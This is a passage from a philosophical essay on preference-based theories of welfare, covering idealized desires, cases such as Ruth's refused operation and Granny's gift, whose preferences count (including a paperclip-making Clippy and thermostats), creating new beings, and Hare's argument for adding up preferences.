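Enoch suspects that idealizers start with actual desires, find that these give absurd results in some cases, and patch the theory by imagining the person with more information until the results improve. He makes an exception for theorists who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many prominent idealizers did that.

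Sobel's main reply is that even if welfare depends on desire, people can be right or wrong about what their options are like. People who run a careful taste test may have you cleanse your palate between ice creams and vary the order in which you try them, without having any opinion about which flavour you ought to like best. Similarly, a desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something other than what the person will get. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which nobody can give her. Sobel adds that a theorist who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to appeal to fully informed desires, because it is so hard to know what they would be.

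He also rejects the idea that only actual desires can connect a person's good to her. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the desires she would form on hearing the answer seemed alien to her.

Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel does seem to have found a good reason for giving people information, but it doesn't explain why idealization should also make someone calmer, kinder or more consistent, as many versions of it do.

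Two cases from Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) show the difference. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would rather donate. Sobel's rationale covers Denny, since he doesn't fully appreciate what he is choosing between. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't have it. She may not be ignorant of anything. A theorist who removes the sadistic desire from Harriet's idealized self sides with one of her desires against another, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should have that authority.

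### Counting what people actually want

Murphy avoids these questions by defending the simpler theory that people are better off when they get what they actually desire. Murphy rejects both of the usual reasons for appealing to informed desires instead: that desires based on false beliefs don't count towards welfare, and that desires a person lacks only because of ignorance do count.

The poisoned glass is less of a problem for this theory than it first appears. The woman wants to drink from the glass, but she also wants to go on living, and drinking would frustrate that desire along with all her plans. Donald Hubin, whose approach Sobel discusses, gives authority only to what a person actually wants for its own sake. The woman wants relief from thirst for its own sake, and the glass only as a means. If a person gets something she asked for and is disappointed, this is a sign that she never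 wanted it for its own sake.

The pineapple case is harder. If someone has no desire for pineapple, the simple theory implies that eating it doesn't benefit her unless it satisfies some other desire, such as a desire for pleasant tastes. Perhaps most people do want pleasant tastes, in which case a friend who puts pineapple on her plate is serving an actual preference.

A benefactor who switched to the simple theory would still sometimes refuse people's requests. She would take the glass away because the woman's desire to live is stronger than her desire for that drink. She could justify this by something the woman wants now, without having to predict what the woman would want in other circumstances. But she would also have to serve some desires that the person would drop on learning more, even where no other desire counts against them. Carlsmith's Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, and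 doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If Alfred wants this robot's happiness for its own sake, a benefactor who goes only by his actual desires has no obvious reason to tell him that it is a robot.

### Can anyone know what every life is like?

Someone who wants to idealize preferences fully has to explain how a person could take in all the relevant information. David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel himself have all doubted that one person could perfectly forecast every option open to her. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare the many first kisses she might have, a person would have to experience each as someone who has never kissed anybody, which she can no longer do after the first.

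This hardly matters for many decisions. Someone choosing between pineapple and mango can try both, and the woman with the glass needs to learn only one fact. But according to a full-information theory, a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew about all the lives she could lead. Some of those lives depend on her not knowing about the others. For example, a nun's life of quiet conviction may feel different to someone who remembers a hundred other lives.

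A being that could hold so much information would also be very unlike the person it advises. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, and he can't explain its appeal to ordinary Joe. He says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake.

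If galaxy Joe's preferences settle what is good for Joe, a benefactor acting for Joe's sake should build the machines. She would be giving him something he neither wants nor understands, and she couldn't explain to him why it was good for him. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog. Few people would, and it is unclear why the galaxy-brained version of a human should have more authority.

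The order in which someone learns things could matter too. Suppose an altruist discovers that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. Carlsmith wonders whether reading it would show her something or brainwash her. Suppose also that a vivid account of a famine would keep the novel from changing her if she read it first, but wouldn't move her if she read it after the novel. Either way she ends up knowing the same facts, but she is an altruist if she read about the famine first and an egoist if she read the novel first. So a benefactor deciding whether to give money to famine relief on her behalf can't get a single answer by asking what she would want if fully informed.

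### Ruth refuses an operation

Ruth, who is seventy, has a failing heart valve. Her nephew can afford only one of three things: an operation, a long course of tablets, or the holiday in Lisbon she has asked for. She refuses both treatments. She thinks one patient in ten dies during the operation, when the true figure is one in 500, and that the tablets are useless. Hospitals also frighten her. She would reluctantly accept a treatment if he had already paid for it, so he wouldn't have to force her.

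The operation does little good unless the patient returns for months of check-ups, and Ruth is so frightened that she would miss most of them. Suppose a calm and fully informed Ruth would care mainly about how many more healthy years she got. With invented figures, the options look like this:

| | Extra healthy years for a calm, informed Ruth | Extra healthy years for Ruth as she is |
|---|---|---|
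| Operation | 10 | 2 |
| Tablets | 4 | 4 |
| Holiday | 0 | 0 |

Ruth actually wants the holiday. If she were calm and informed, she would choose the operation for herself, because she would attend the check-ups and gain 10 years, compared with 4 from the tablets. But the informed Ruth would advise the actual, frightened Ruth to take the tablets, because the operation would give the frightened Ruth only 2 years. Railton's version therefore does better here than asking what the informed Ruth would choose for herself, which would lead a nephew to pay for the treatment that does Ruth less good.

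The adviser would probably also want someone to tell Ruth the true figures. If Ruth then asked for the tablets, her actual and idealized wishes would agree, and her nephew could help her without overruling her.

But suppose she listens, believes the figures and still refuses the operation, even with somebody to take her to every check-up. She dreads lying unconscious while strangers open her chest, which is what the operation involves. Whether her informed self would accept now depends on how we define that self. If idealization only adds facts, the dread may remain and the informed Ruth may also refuse, but if it also makes her calm, she accepts. Brandt's repeated exposure might or might not reduce the dread. Even complete knowledge of heart valves would not settle which of these versions of Ruth her nephew should listen to.

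### The "real" self

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a warning that applies to anyone who thinks of the calm Ruth as the real one. Berlin accepted that it can sometimes be right to coerce people for the sake of a goal they would pursue if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion, because their "real" selves have already chosen the goal, whatever they say. Someone who believes this can ignore people's actual wishes, and even bully them, on behalf of their "real" selves.

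Berlin was writing about politics, and a theory of welfare doesn't by itself permit anyone to coerce Ruth. But his warning also applies to gentler kinds of pressure. If her nephew pays for the operation and tells her, "I overruled you because I thought it was best," they can argue about whether he should have. He is then like Granny, who knows that Billy wants an Xbox and that she is buying him something else. If he instead tells Ruth that he only did what she really wanted, he denies that there is anything to argue about.

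Economists who advise governments face a similar problem. Traditional economics assumes that people have stable preferences and aims to satisfy them, but experiments show that choices often depend on irrelevant features of the context. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, say that a common response is to treat such choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They call this "preference purification" and argue that it pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, finds the same picture in the idea that people have latent preferences which psychological factors distort.

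Suppose a diner choosing between cake and fruit takes whichever is at the front of the counter, even though she knows all about both. A planner puts the fruit in front and says he is helping her get what she really wants. But she may have no preference between the two that doesn't depend on where they are placed. In that case he hasn't uncovered her preference, and he should admit that he moved the fruit because he thinks it is better for her.

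In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends preference purification without assuming an inner rational agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and bases his account on the second. A planner could then ask what someone's preferences would be if they were coherent, without supposing that the person already has a coherent set.

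This removes the implausible psychology, but there may be several ways to make the same preferences coherent. Carlsmith gives the example of Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to trade her holiday tickets in circles. She has to give up one of these preferences, and which one she gives up determines where she most wants to go.

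| Preference she gives up | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Carlsmith stipulates that Francene would settle on the first order if she reflected. Without that stipulation, coherence alone gives a benefactor no reason to buy her one ticket over another. The strengths of her preferences might help, but the benefactor would then need a reason to base the choice on them.

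### Who chooses the procedure?

When procedures disagree, somebody has to choose between them. Carlsmith looks for a way to make this choice that isn't arbitrary.

One possibility is that some procedure for idealizing preferences is best regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Full information is the strongest candidate, because a person who has it is missing no facts about the world. But she would still have to decide how to weigh general principles against intuitions about particular cases, and whether to trust her calm feelings over her agitated ones. If there is no independent truth about value, it is hard to say why calm should count as seeing clearly and agitation as bias.

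The procedure could instead be the one the person herself favours. If Ruth said that she trusts her calm judgment more than her fear, her nephew would have a good reason to follow her calm judgment. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about what to want, and they can also favour bad methods. Someone might happily freeze her beliefs for ever at twenty, or agree to stare at a hypnotic pattern of pixels that will rearrange her values.

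It would be circular to reply that she wouldn't favour such a method if she were more idealized. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select. Requiring that she endorse a procedure after going through it doesn't help much either. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she might well look back on the brainwashing as the moment she realized what matters.

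Carlsmith thinks idealization can still be useful despite these problems. Different procedures may agree, and even if they don't, he doubts that any remotely plausible version of himself would want to torture cats or devote his resources to eating bricks. A benefactor can rely on this sort of agreement. For example, almost every idealized version of the thirsty woman would want the poisoned glass taken away.

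When idealized versions of a person disagree, Carlsmith thinks she has to choose which of them to listen to, and that she partly creates her values by choosing. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith writes, "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," and says the friend could simply reject that self.

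This may be good advice for someone deciding how to live, but it makes a benefactor's task harder. If Ruth's values depend partly on a choice she hasn't made, her nephew can't discover them by predicting what various idealized Ruths would say. He might prefer the calm Ruth because he admires calm, much as Granny prefers wildflowers. If he follows the calm Ruth's preferences without asking the actual Ruth, he makes her choice for her.

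The nephew can reduce the problem by idealizing Ruth's preferences in small steps that she approves. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed something like this, with each step of reflection endorsing the next. The nephew could ask Ruth whether she would like to see the real figures, then whether she would talk to someone who has had the operation, and stop when she has heard enough. He would then act on a preference she had actually reached. But that preference might still be far from what she would want if she were fully informed, so he would have given up some of the idealization to avoid imposing on her. A donor can't do this for people she will never meet.

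The cases against the first horn don't reveal this difficulty, because Joe, Sally and Bob already want what they would want on reflection. In such cases, a benefactor who serves people's idealized preferences also gives them what they ask for, so she avoids imposing on them, as the second horn is meant to ensure. She doesn't impose on the woman with the poisoned glass either, because the woman would accept the correction as soon as she understood it. She avoids imposing on Ruth only if Ruth has some say in how her wishes are idealized. Otherwise the benefactor imposes something of her own by choosing the procedure, though less than a hedonist might, because she still has to start from what Ruth cares about.

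## Whose preferences count?

A benefactor who knew what everyone would want on reflection would still have to decide who counts as "everyone". Carlsmith illustrates the problem with two versions of Clippy. One is conscious and lies awake at night imagining paperclips and hoping that people will make more of them. Carlsmith would happily make her a few, even if she never found out, though he isn't sure how much he would spend. The other is a mobile factory with no consciousness or emotion, whose software reliably turns raw material into paperclips. When he imagines this factory spreading over everything it owns, he loses sympathy for it.

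Carlsmith finds the difference hard to justify. If preferences deserve weight because they are preferences, and a system can have them without being conscious, then the factory's preferences should count too. Someone who also requires consciousness seems to do so because conscious beings arouse her sympathy. But he isn't keen to work for an unconscious factory either.

A hedonist thinks welfare consists of feelings, so she can easily explain why feeling matters, even if she struggles to find out which beings feel anything. A preference utilitarian needs a separate explanation of why feeling matters.

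### From factories to forest fires

People often attribute preferences to things because this helps predict their behavior. "The thermostat wants the room at 22.5 degrees" is a quick way to say when it will turn on the heating. Carlsmith points out that if this is all it takes to have a preference, then viruses, corporations, religions, electrons and forest fires may have preferences too, and a preference utilitarian would have to weigh a fire's preference for dry wood against the preferences of the people whose houses are in its path.

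The fact that fires and thermostats can't return a favour is a reason not to trade with them, but a benevolent agent needs a different reason to exclude them. Otherwise she would also have to exclude any person or animal too weak to repay her. Brain size and complexity don't help much either, since they seem to have more to do with how conscious something is than with whether it has preferences.

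Tomasik accepts part of this slide. He might give a thermostat's preference an extremely tiny weight, but thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. He argues that animals are like very complicated thermostats, using sensors and actions to keep themselves in a stable state, but that their thoughts, feelings and memories add weight. One could ignore anything below some threshold of complexity, but without a threshold he finds it natural to give even thermostats a little weight.

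Tiny weights can add up if enough things have them. Tomasik considers whether microscopic physical processes might outweigh everything else because there are so many of them, and replies that a bond between two atoms is far simpler than a thermostat. But a glass of water contains more than 10²⁵ such bonds. Their simplicity solves the problem only if each bond's weight is small enough to offset their number, and nothing about preferences guarantees that it is. Giving no weight to anything below some threshold would avoid the problem, but someone has to choose the threshold.

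Companies are a harder case than thermostats because they strategically pursue goals that may not match what any employee consciously wants. Tomasik doesn't currently care about companies apart from the people in them. He is more inclined to care about unconscious aliens, and suspects this is because he can imagine being an alien more easily than being a company. If so, he is relying on the same sort of sympathy that Carlsmith distrusts.

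The unconscious factory might also be impossible. Tomasik suggests that conscious emotion consists largely of having drives, representing changes in expected reward, and thinking about how to get what one wants. If so, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have it. However, he also quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who describes mathematically optimal problem solvers that need nothing like an explicit concept of consciousness.

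### Four kinds of wanting

People may mean four different things when they talk about a being's preferences or subjective welfare. Distinguishing them makes it easier to say what the factory lacks.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic state | Feeling good or bad | Clippy's joy at a heap of paperclips |
| Felt desire | A pull or aversion that takes hold of one's attention | Her craving for more of them |
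| Belief-like preference | A judgment that one thing is better than another | Her view that a world with more paperclips is better |
| Choice-based preference | What one chooses or would choose | Her making paperclips whenever she can |

The conscious Clippy has all four, while the factory has at most the last, and only if its behaviour counts as choice. In humans, the four can conflict. For example, an addict may crave and choose to take a drug that he no longer enjoys and believes he would be better off without.

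Choosing something doesn't seem to give a being a stake in it. Heathwood imagines a being that plays chess the way a computer does. It tries to win, but without enthusiasm, and it doesn't mind losing, so it seems to get nothing out of winning. Being aware of its own plans wouldn't obviously change this if nothing ever felt good or bad to it or seemed worth doing. Conversely, people with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can hardly move. They have lost almost every means of acting on their wishes, but what happens to them matters just as much.

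A benefactor therefore has a reason to ignore the apparent preferences of forest fires, whether or not she likes fires. Behaviour is often good evidence that someone cares about something, but fires and thermostats don't care about anything, so their behaviour can't be evidence that they do.

She still has to decide what to do about beings that have only some of the other three. Tomasik's example is a mouse in pain. The mouse doesn't think "I wish this pain would stop", but the pain still matters to it, so a benefactor who counted only judgments would overlook its pain. But hedonic states may matter partly because of the desires that come with them. People with pain asymbolia feel pain without finding it unpleasant, which doesn't seem very bad to Tomasik.

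### Can something want without being conscious?

In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) argues that a being that cannot be conscious might still have desires of the kind that matter. This conflicts with the common intuition that we should care only about beings with a point of view. Zershaaneh Qureshi put that intuition to him in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

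Mogensen rejects a short argument that a being can have welfare without being conscious. You can want a holiday in the Seychelles for years while hardly ever thinking about it, so a desire needn't be conscious. If fulfilled desires make a life go better, then life could go better or worse for a being that is never conscious. But this argument would also apply to corporations, and, as Mogensen writes, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung."

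Mogensen replies with Heathwood's distinction between a mere disposition to pursue something, which needn't be conscious, and a desire whose object attracts us. Only the second kind bears on welfare. Mogensen interprets this attraction as a positive emotion or similar state directed at the thing desired, or at least a disposition to have one. Corporations have no such states or dispositions. So the question becomes whether emotions have to be conscious.

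He gives several reasons to doubt that they do. The driver of an out-of-control car may be too busy steering to notice her terror until the car stops and she sees how deeply her fingernails have dug into the wheel. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but did affect how much of a lemon-lime drink the thirsty ones poured and drank. Sceptics reply that the participants may have had conscious feelings too faint or brief to report.

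Even if unconscious emotions exist, they might not matter morally. Mogensen discusses a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which robots on a distant planet have no conscious experience but make art, form friendships and raise families. A scientist captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs the scientist to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to go on, because the robots are agents with preferences about their own lives. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but disagrees about why. He argues that the mother's desperation is what moves us, since corporations are also agents in Kagan's sense and breaking one up doesn't horrify us.

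Mogensen admits that it is hard to imagine her desperation while remembering that she feels nothing, because we normally recognise feeling from pleading like hers. He therefore gives the case only limited weight. He thinks it reasonable to give at least modest credence to the idea that emotion without consciousness is enough for welfare. He is much more confident that satisfying a desire benefits a being only if something like emotion is involved.

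Some animals could meet the requirement whether or not they are conscious. Mogensen describes experiments in which a shadow like a predator's passed repeatedly over fruit flies. The flies stayed agitated for tens of seconds after the shadow had gone, and the number of passes affected whether hungry flies returned to their food. An AI system with no body might fail the requirement, since on many theories emotions involve monitoring the state of one's body. Mogensen worries, however, that such theories fit only living things.

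The philosopher David Chalmers imagines conscious beings called Vulcans, who have serious moral and intellectual goals but never feel pleasure or suffering. If they have no emotions of any kind, Mogensen is comfortable saying that they don't benefit from having their desires satisfied. He adds that killing them could still be wrong, either because other things are good for them or because conscious beings deserve respect even if nothing can benefit them.

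But a Vulcan might have a complaint much like Joe's. Suppose a Vulcan has thought carefully about what it wants and asks a benefactor for help with a mathematical proof. If she declines because the proof would do it no good, she is using a restricted preference theory that excludes everything the Vulcan wants. So a preference utilitarian can exclude corporations and fires by requiring emotion, but this brings back the first horn of the dilemma for any being that can care about something without feeling anything.

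### Beings who may never exist

A benefactor's choices also affect who comes into existence. Before deciding whether to create someone called Wilbur, Carlsmith would ask how good life would be for him. If welfare is pleasure, this is fairly simple. Wilbur gets a score in each world that contains him and 0 in every other, because he can't enjoy anything if he never lives.

Preferences are different, because people care about worlds that don't contain them. Suppose a benefactor has enough steel for 1,000 paperclips. She could make them all herself, leave the steel alone, or create Clippy, who would use up much of the steel and make 600 paperclips in her lifetime. Clippy wants paperclips and doesn't care who makes them or whether she exists, so she would rank 1,000 paperclips without her above 600 with her, and 600 above none.

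There are at least three rules the benefactor could follow.

- **Every world:** count the preferences of every possible being in every world.
- **Existence:** count a being's preferences only in worlds where it exists, and give it 0 elsewhere.
- **Frustration:** count only frustrated preferences, and only those of beings who exist.

Let Clippy's satisfaction be one point per paperclip, and her frustration one point for each paperclip short of 1,000.

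| Rule | Create Clippy | Make 1,000 paperclips | Leave the steel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every world | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Existence | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Frustration | −400 | 0 | 0 |

Under the every-world rule, the benefactor should spend her time making paperclips for Clippy, who will never exist. This is a strange way to be kind, even though Clippy would want the paperclips and would be angry to learn that the benefactor had created her instead of making them.

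Under the existence rule, the benefactor should create Clippy, who will then wish she had not been created. The rule also scores the other two options equally, at 0, though Clippy greatly prefers one to the other. And it depends on a zero point, the level at which her existence starts to count as good. Her preferences don't determine that level, because even with their strengths included, they only show how much better one world is than another from her point of view. If we scored 1,000 paperclips at 0 and 600 at −400, her preferences would be the same, but creating her would be worse under the rule than not creating her.

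The frustration rule comes from the German philosopher Christoph Fehige, who calls his position antifrustrationism. He holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. Tomasik quotes his claim that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers." The benefactor therefore should not create Clippy and needn't make any paperclips. If Clippy already existed, the benefactor would have reason to make them, because every missing paperclip would frustrate Clippy.

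This seems the most sensible of the three verdicts on Clippy, but the reasoning behind it has an awful consequence. Carlsmith observes that views of this kind favour nothingness over a utopia plus a single papercut. On such views, the utopia's billions of satisfied wishes add nothing, the papercut counts against it, and an empty world contains no frustration. An antifrustrationist can say that people who already exist want to go on living, so her view doesn't permit her to empty the world, but she would still have to regret that the utopia was ever started.

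### Every ranking and its reverse

The every-world rule has another problem, because Clippy is only one of infinitely many possible beings. For any way of ranking worlds, there could be a being who ranked them that way and didn't care whether she existed. Carlsmith wonders whether adding up all these rankings would lead to total neutrality, since each may have an opposite.

With a finite number of beings, it would. Write *u*(*w*) for how strongly a being favours world *w*, and suppose that each being has a counterpart whose preferences are the exact reverse and equally strong, so that the counterpart gives the same world −*u*(*w*). Then for every world:

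*u*(*w*) + (−*u*(*w*)) = 0

Clippy gives the world with 1,000 paperclips a score of 1,000, and a possible being who hates paperclips just as much gives it −1,000. They give the world with 600 paperclips scores of 600 and −600. The scores of every such pair sum to 0 in every world, so the total for each world is 0 and no world ranks above any other. Adding a constant to anyone's scores wouldn't break the tie, because it would change every world's total by the same amount.

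The same cancellation affects wishes we care about more. Joe wants to be rid of his toothache, but some possible being wants just as strongly for him to keep it. If both wishes count equally, the benefactor has no reason to call a dentist.

She might respond by giving actual beings more weight than merely possible ones, say twice as much. But the preferences of all possible beings, including the actual ones, still sum to 0 when each being counts once. Only the extra weight given to actual beings remains, so the result is the same as if she had counted only their preferences. She would also have to say who is actual when that depends on what she does, as it does with Clippy.

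But there are infinitely many possible rankings, so even the total of 0 isn't secure. Suppose that, in some world, infinitely many beings score +1 and infinitely many score −1. If we add them in pairs, we get

(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0.

If we set aside one of the positive scores and pair off the rest, we get

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1.

We could also add two positive scores for each negative one. Because there are infinitely many of both, we would still count every being, but the running total would grow without limit. Possible beings have no natural order, so no order gives the correct answer, and the sum is undefined.

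A benefactor could get a definite answer by giving the rankings different weights, small enough for the total to converge. If each ranking has the same weight as its reverse, the answer is 0 again. If she gives more weight to, say, rankings that favour happy puppies, the total will too, but only because of the weights she picked.

### Satisfaction, or the things preferred

Counting only actual beings avoids all this, but the benefactor can still add to their number or change what they want. Whether she should depends on an ambiguity in preference utilitarianism. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about how intrinsic value is based on preferences for a preference utilitarian. On Österberg's satisfaction interpretation, intrinsic value lies in people's preferences being satisfied, while on Rabinowicz's object interpretation, it lies in whatever people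 prefer.

Suppose Joe wants a utopia. On the satisfaction interpretation, the benefactor tries to bring about a state in which Joe wants something and gets it. On the object interpretation, she tries to bring about the utopia, and Joe's wanting it is her reason. Rabinowicz and Österberg compare the first benefactor to a benevolent spectator who looks at everyone's situation from outside, and the second to a participant who enters into other people's projects as if they were her own.

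If people's wishes are fixed, both benefactors will usually do the same thing. Mogensen, following the philosopher Eden Lin, doubts that the corresponding theories of what is good for an individual really differ. But the benefactors treat new wishes differently. In an example Tomasik gives, inspired by Lukas Gloor, you could make everyone want 2 + 2 to equal 4. Everyone would then have one more satisfied preference, so on the satisfaction interpretation you would have improved the world. On the object interpretation you would have achieved nothing, because 2 + 2 was already 4 and nobody had wanted to acquire this preference.

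Someone who valued satisfaction could go further and mass-produce beings whose wishes are easy to satisfy. Carlsmith imagines a universe filled with tiny unconscious agents, each of which wants a single computer bit to be on. Requiring emotion, as Mogensen does, would mean that the agents also had to be pleased that their bits were on. They might then take more resources to build, but if they still took few enough, a benefactor who valued satisfaction should build them instead of a hospital. Carlsmith admits that this isn't the most charitable picture of the view, but he expects it to be even less appealing than filling the universe with pleasure.

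The object interpretation avoids this as long as the benefactor starts from wishes that already exist. It is less clear how she should treat people who don't exist yet. Tomasik notes that the value of each choice depends on which beings it creates, while the choice of which beings to create depends on its value. He tentatively suggests judging each option by the wishes of everyone who would exist if she chose it. If she creates Clippy, somebody will exist who wishes she had made the paperclips herself, but if she doesn't, nobody will care about paperclips, so nobody will object.

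This works for Clippy, but it may not always give an answer. Suppose the benefactor must create either Ada or Bea, and each, if created, would wish the benefactor had created the other. Then either choice is wrong by the wishes of the one created.

### A pill for Billy

Granny could settle her disagreement with Billy by changing his mind. Suppose his desire for an Xbox has a strength of 8 and his desire for the wildflower guide has a strength of 2. She has a harmless pill that would remove his desire for the Xbox and raise his desire for the guide to 10.

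| | Xbox | Guide | Guide and pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of the wishes he ends up with | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Frustration of the wishes he ends up with | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Satisfaction of the wishes he has now | 8 | 2 | 2 |

If Granny values satisfaction as such, she should give Billy the pill, which replaces his frustrated wish for an Xbox with a passion for wildflowers. Surprisingly, Fehige's antifrustrationism doesn't rule this out. It gives her no credit for creating the new passion, but the pill also removes a frustrated wish. Antifrustrationists who want to object have to count that wish as frustrated even after it is gone. They need a similar rule to explain why killing someone painlessly is wrong, since that also ends all his wishes.

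The pill passes even the strong form of the golden rule test if we ask Billy afterwards. He will be delighted with the guide and won't wish Granny had acted differently, but only because she changed his wishes. If the test is meant to protect people from having someone else's will imposed on them, it has to be based on the wishes Billy has before she interferes with them.

On the object interpretation, Granny should go by the last row and buy the Xbox. This interpretation still allows for changing what people want in some cases. An addict may wish to be free of his craving, and a benefactor who helps him lose it gives him something he wants. Billy has no wish to lose his interest in the Xbox.

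The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A benefactor could similarly be in favour of satisfying existing preferences but neutral about creating new ones that would be satisfied. She would then have no reason to give Billy the pill, to make everyone care about arithmetic, or to build beings who want a bit to be on.

However, she can't ignore wishes that don't exist yet. A young smoker may not care about his lungs, but he will care when he is sixty. She can deal with this by counting every wish that will exist regardless of what she does. Some changes of mind are also shallower than they look. Tomasik gives the example of a boy who wants to be a paleontologist and later chooses another career. If the boy mainly wanted work he would enjoy, and was wrong about which work that would be, his later career still satisfies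 his earlier wish.

Nor can she be neutral about every wish she creates. If she made a being that desperately wanted never to have existed, she would surely have done something bad, even though its wish depended on her choice. So she needs an asymmetry on which creating frustrated wishes counts against an act, but creating satisfied ones doesn't count in its favour. Antifrustrationism is one version, and it is so strict that a single papercut makes a utopia worse than an empty world. On a milder version, the satisfied wishes that an act creates can cancel out the frustrated ones it creates, but can do no more than that. A benefactor who held this version would be indifferent between the utopia with its papercut and an empty world. This is better than preferring the empty world, though many people would still think that she should prefer the utopia.

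The approach works best for adults with settled wishes. A baby has very few, and much of what she will come to care about depends on how her parents raise her. She may come to love music if they give her piano lessons, or mountains if they take her climbing, and she may later be glad of either choice. Her parents can't decide between the two by considering only the wishes she would have however they raised her, because those may not include music or mountains. They have to rely at least partly on their own ideas about what is worth wanting, much as Granny did when she chose the guide.

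## What happens when everyone's preferences are added up?

A benefactor who has decided whose preferences count still has to decide what to do when those preferences conflict. A preference utilitarian adds them up, weighted by strength. Carlsmith finds this somewhat appealing. He imagines turning the part of himself devoted to altruism into an "everyone slot", which simply helps all the other agents get more of what they want.

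This explains why someone might want to add up preferences. R. M. Hare, Singer's teacher, thought that anyone who makes moral judgments is committed to doing so.

### Hare's argument

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, explains the argument with an example. Two students, John and Mary, are waiting for their lecturer at his department. It is a beautiful day and he would like to cycle there, but they would like him to drive, because he would arrive sooner. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and their preferences against it have strengths of 3 and 2. Hare's reasoning goes like this:

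1. A moral judgment applies to all similar situations, including imaginary ones in which people have swapped places. If the lecturer judges that he ought to cycle, he must also accept cycling in the case where he is John, with John's character and desires, and in the case where he is Mary.
2. If he fully knows what he would want in John's place, he now has an equally strong preference about what should happen in that case. So he acquires a preference of strength 3 against cycling if he were John, and one of strength 2 against cycling if he were Mary.
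3. The conflict between three people has become a conflict between three preferences of his own, which he can settle by weighing them. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he ought to drive.

Hare thought step 2 was true because of what "I" means, since to think of someone as "I" is partly to endorse what that person wants. But a kind man can know that he would enjoy cruelty if he were a sadist, and still not want any cruelty to happen in that case. The step also requires the new preference to be as strong as the original. Carlsmith felt some pull to add a tennis ball to the far-away box, but he didn't claim to want it as much as the man did.

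Several philosophers have noticed a gap in step 3. The lecturer's three preferences are about different situations, so they don't conflict, and cycling today would frustrate neither of the new ones. He can want to cycle today and also want the lecturer to drive in an imaginary case where he himself is John, just as he can want an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it doesn't.

He still needs a single judgment that covers all three situations. Hare's own method seems to involve extending one preference to the other situations and checking whether it is outweighed there. This works for two people, because the stronger preference prevails. With three people, the lecturer's preference, with a strength of 4, outweighs John's 3 in one imaginary situation and Mary's 2 in the other, even though John's and Mary's preferences together outweigh the lecturer's.

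Ingmar Persson suggested that the lecturer pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat each possibility as equally likely. He would then average 4, −3 and −2, get −1/3, and decide to drive. Hare didn't want his argument to depend on pretending, and Rabinowicz agrees that premises one only pretends to accept can't support a conclusion one really accepts.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed instead that the lecturer replace his three preferences with a single one for all three situations, changing his mind as little as possible. The result depends on how he measures the change. If he minimizes the sum of the squared differences, he ends up at the average. If he minimizes the sum of the differences themselves, he ends up at the middle value, which is −2. He drives in both cases. But if the strengths were 6, −1 and −1, the average would be 4/3, so he would cycle. The middle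 value would be −1, so he would drive, which is also what a majority of the three want.

So this repair supports preference utilitarianism only if squaring is the right measure. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness. Utilitarians don't care how satisfaction is distributed, and Rabinowicz says he can't explain why squaring should lead to their view.

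Daniel Elstein suggested another repair. Before reaching a verdict, the lecturer could extend all three preferences to all three situations, treating each as one consideration for or against cycling. He would then have considerations of 4, −3 and −2 in every situation and could weigh them as Hare wanted. This seems the most natural of the three repairs, but like the others it depends on step 2. A benefactor who doubts that imagining someone's wish gives her an equally strong wish can still add up preferences, but Hare hasn't shown that she must.

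### Apples, bananas and cherries

Hare largely assumed that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared. *Sources of Transitivity* shows why this matters with an example in which Alan, Betty and Chico have to share one kind of fruit.

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
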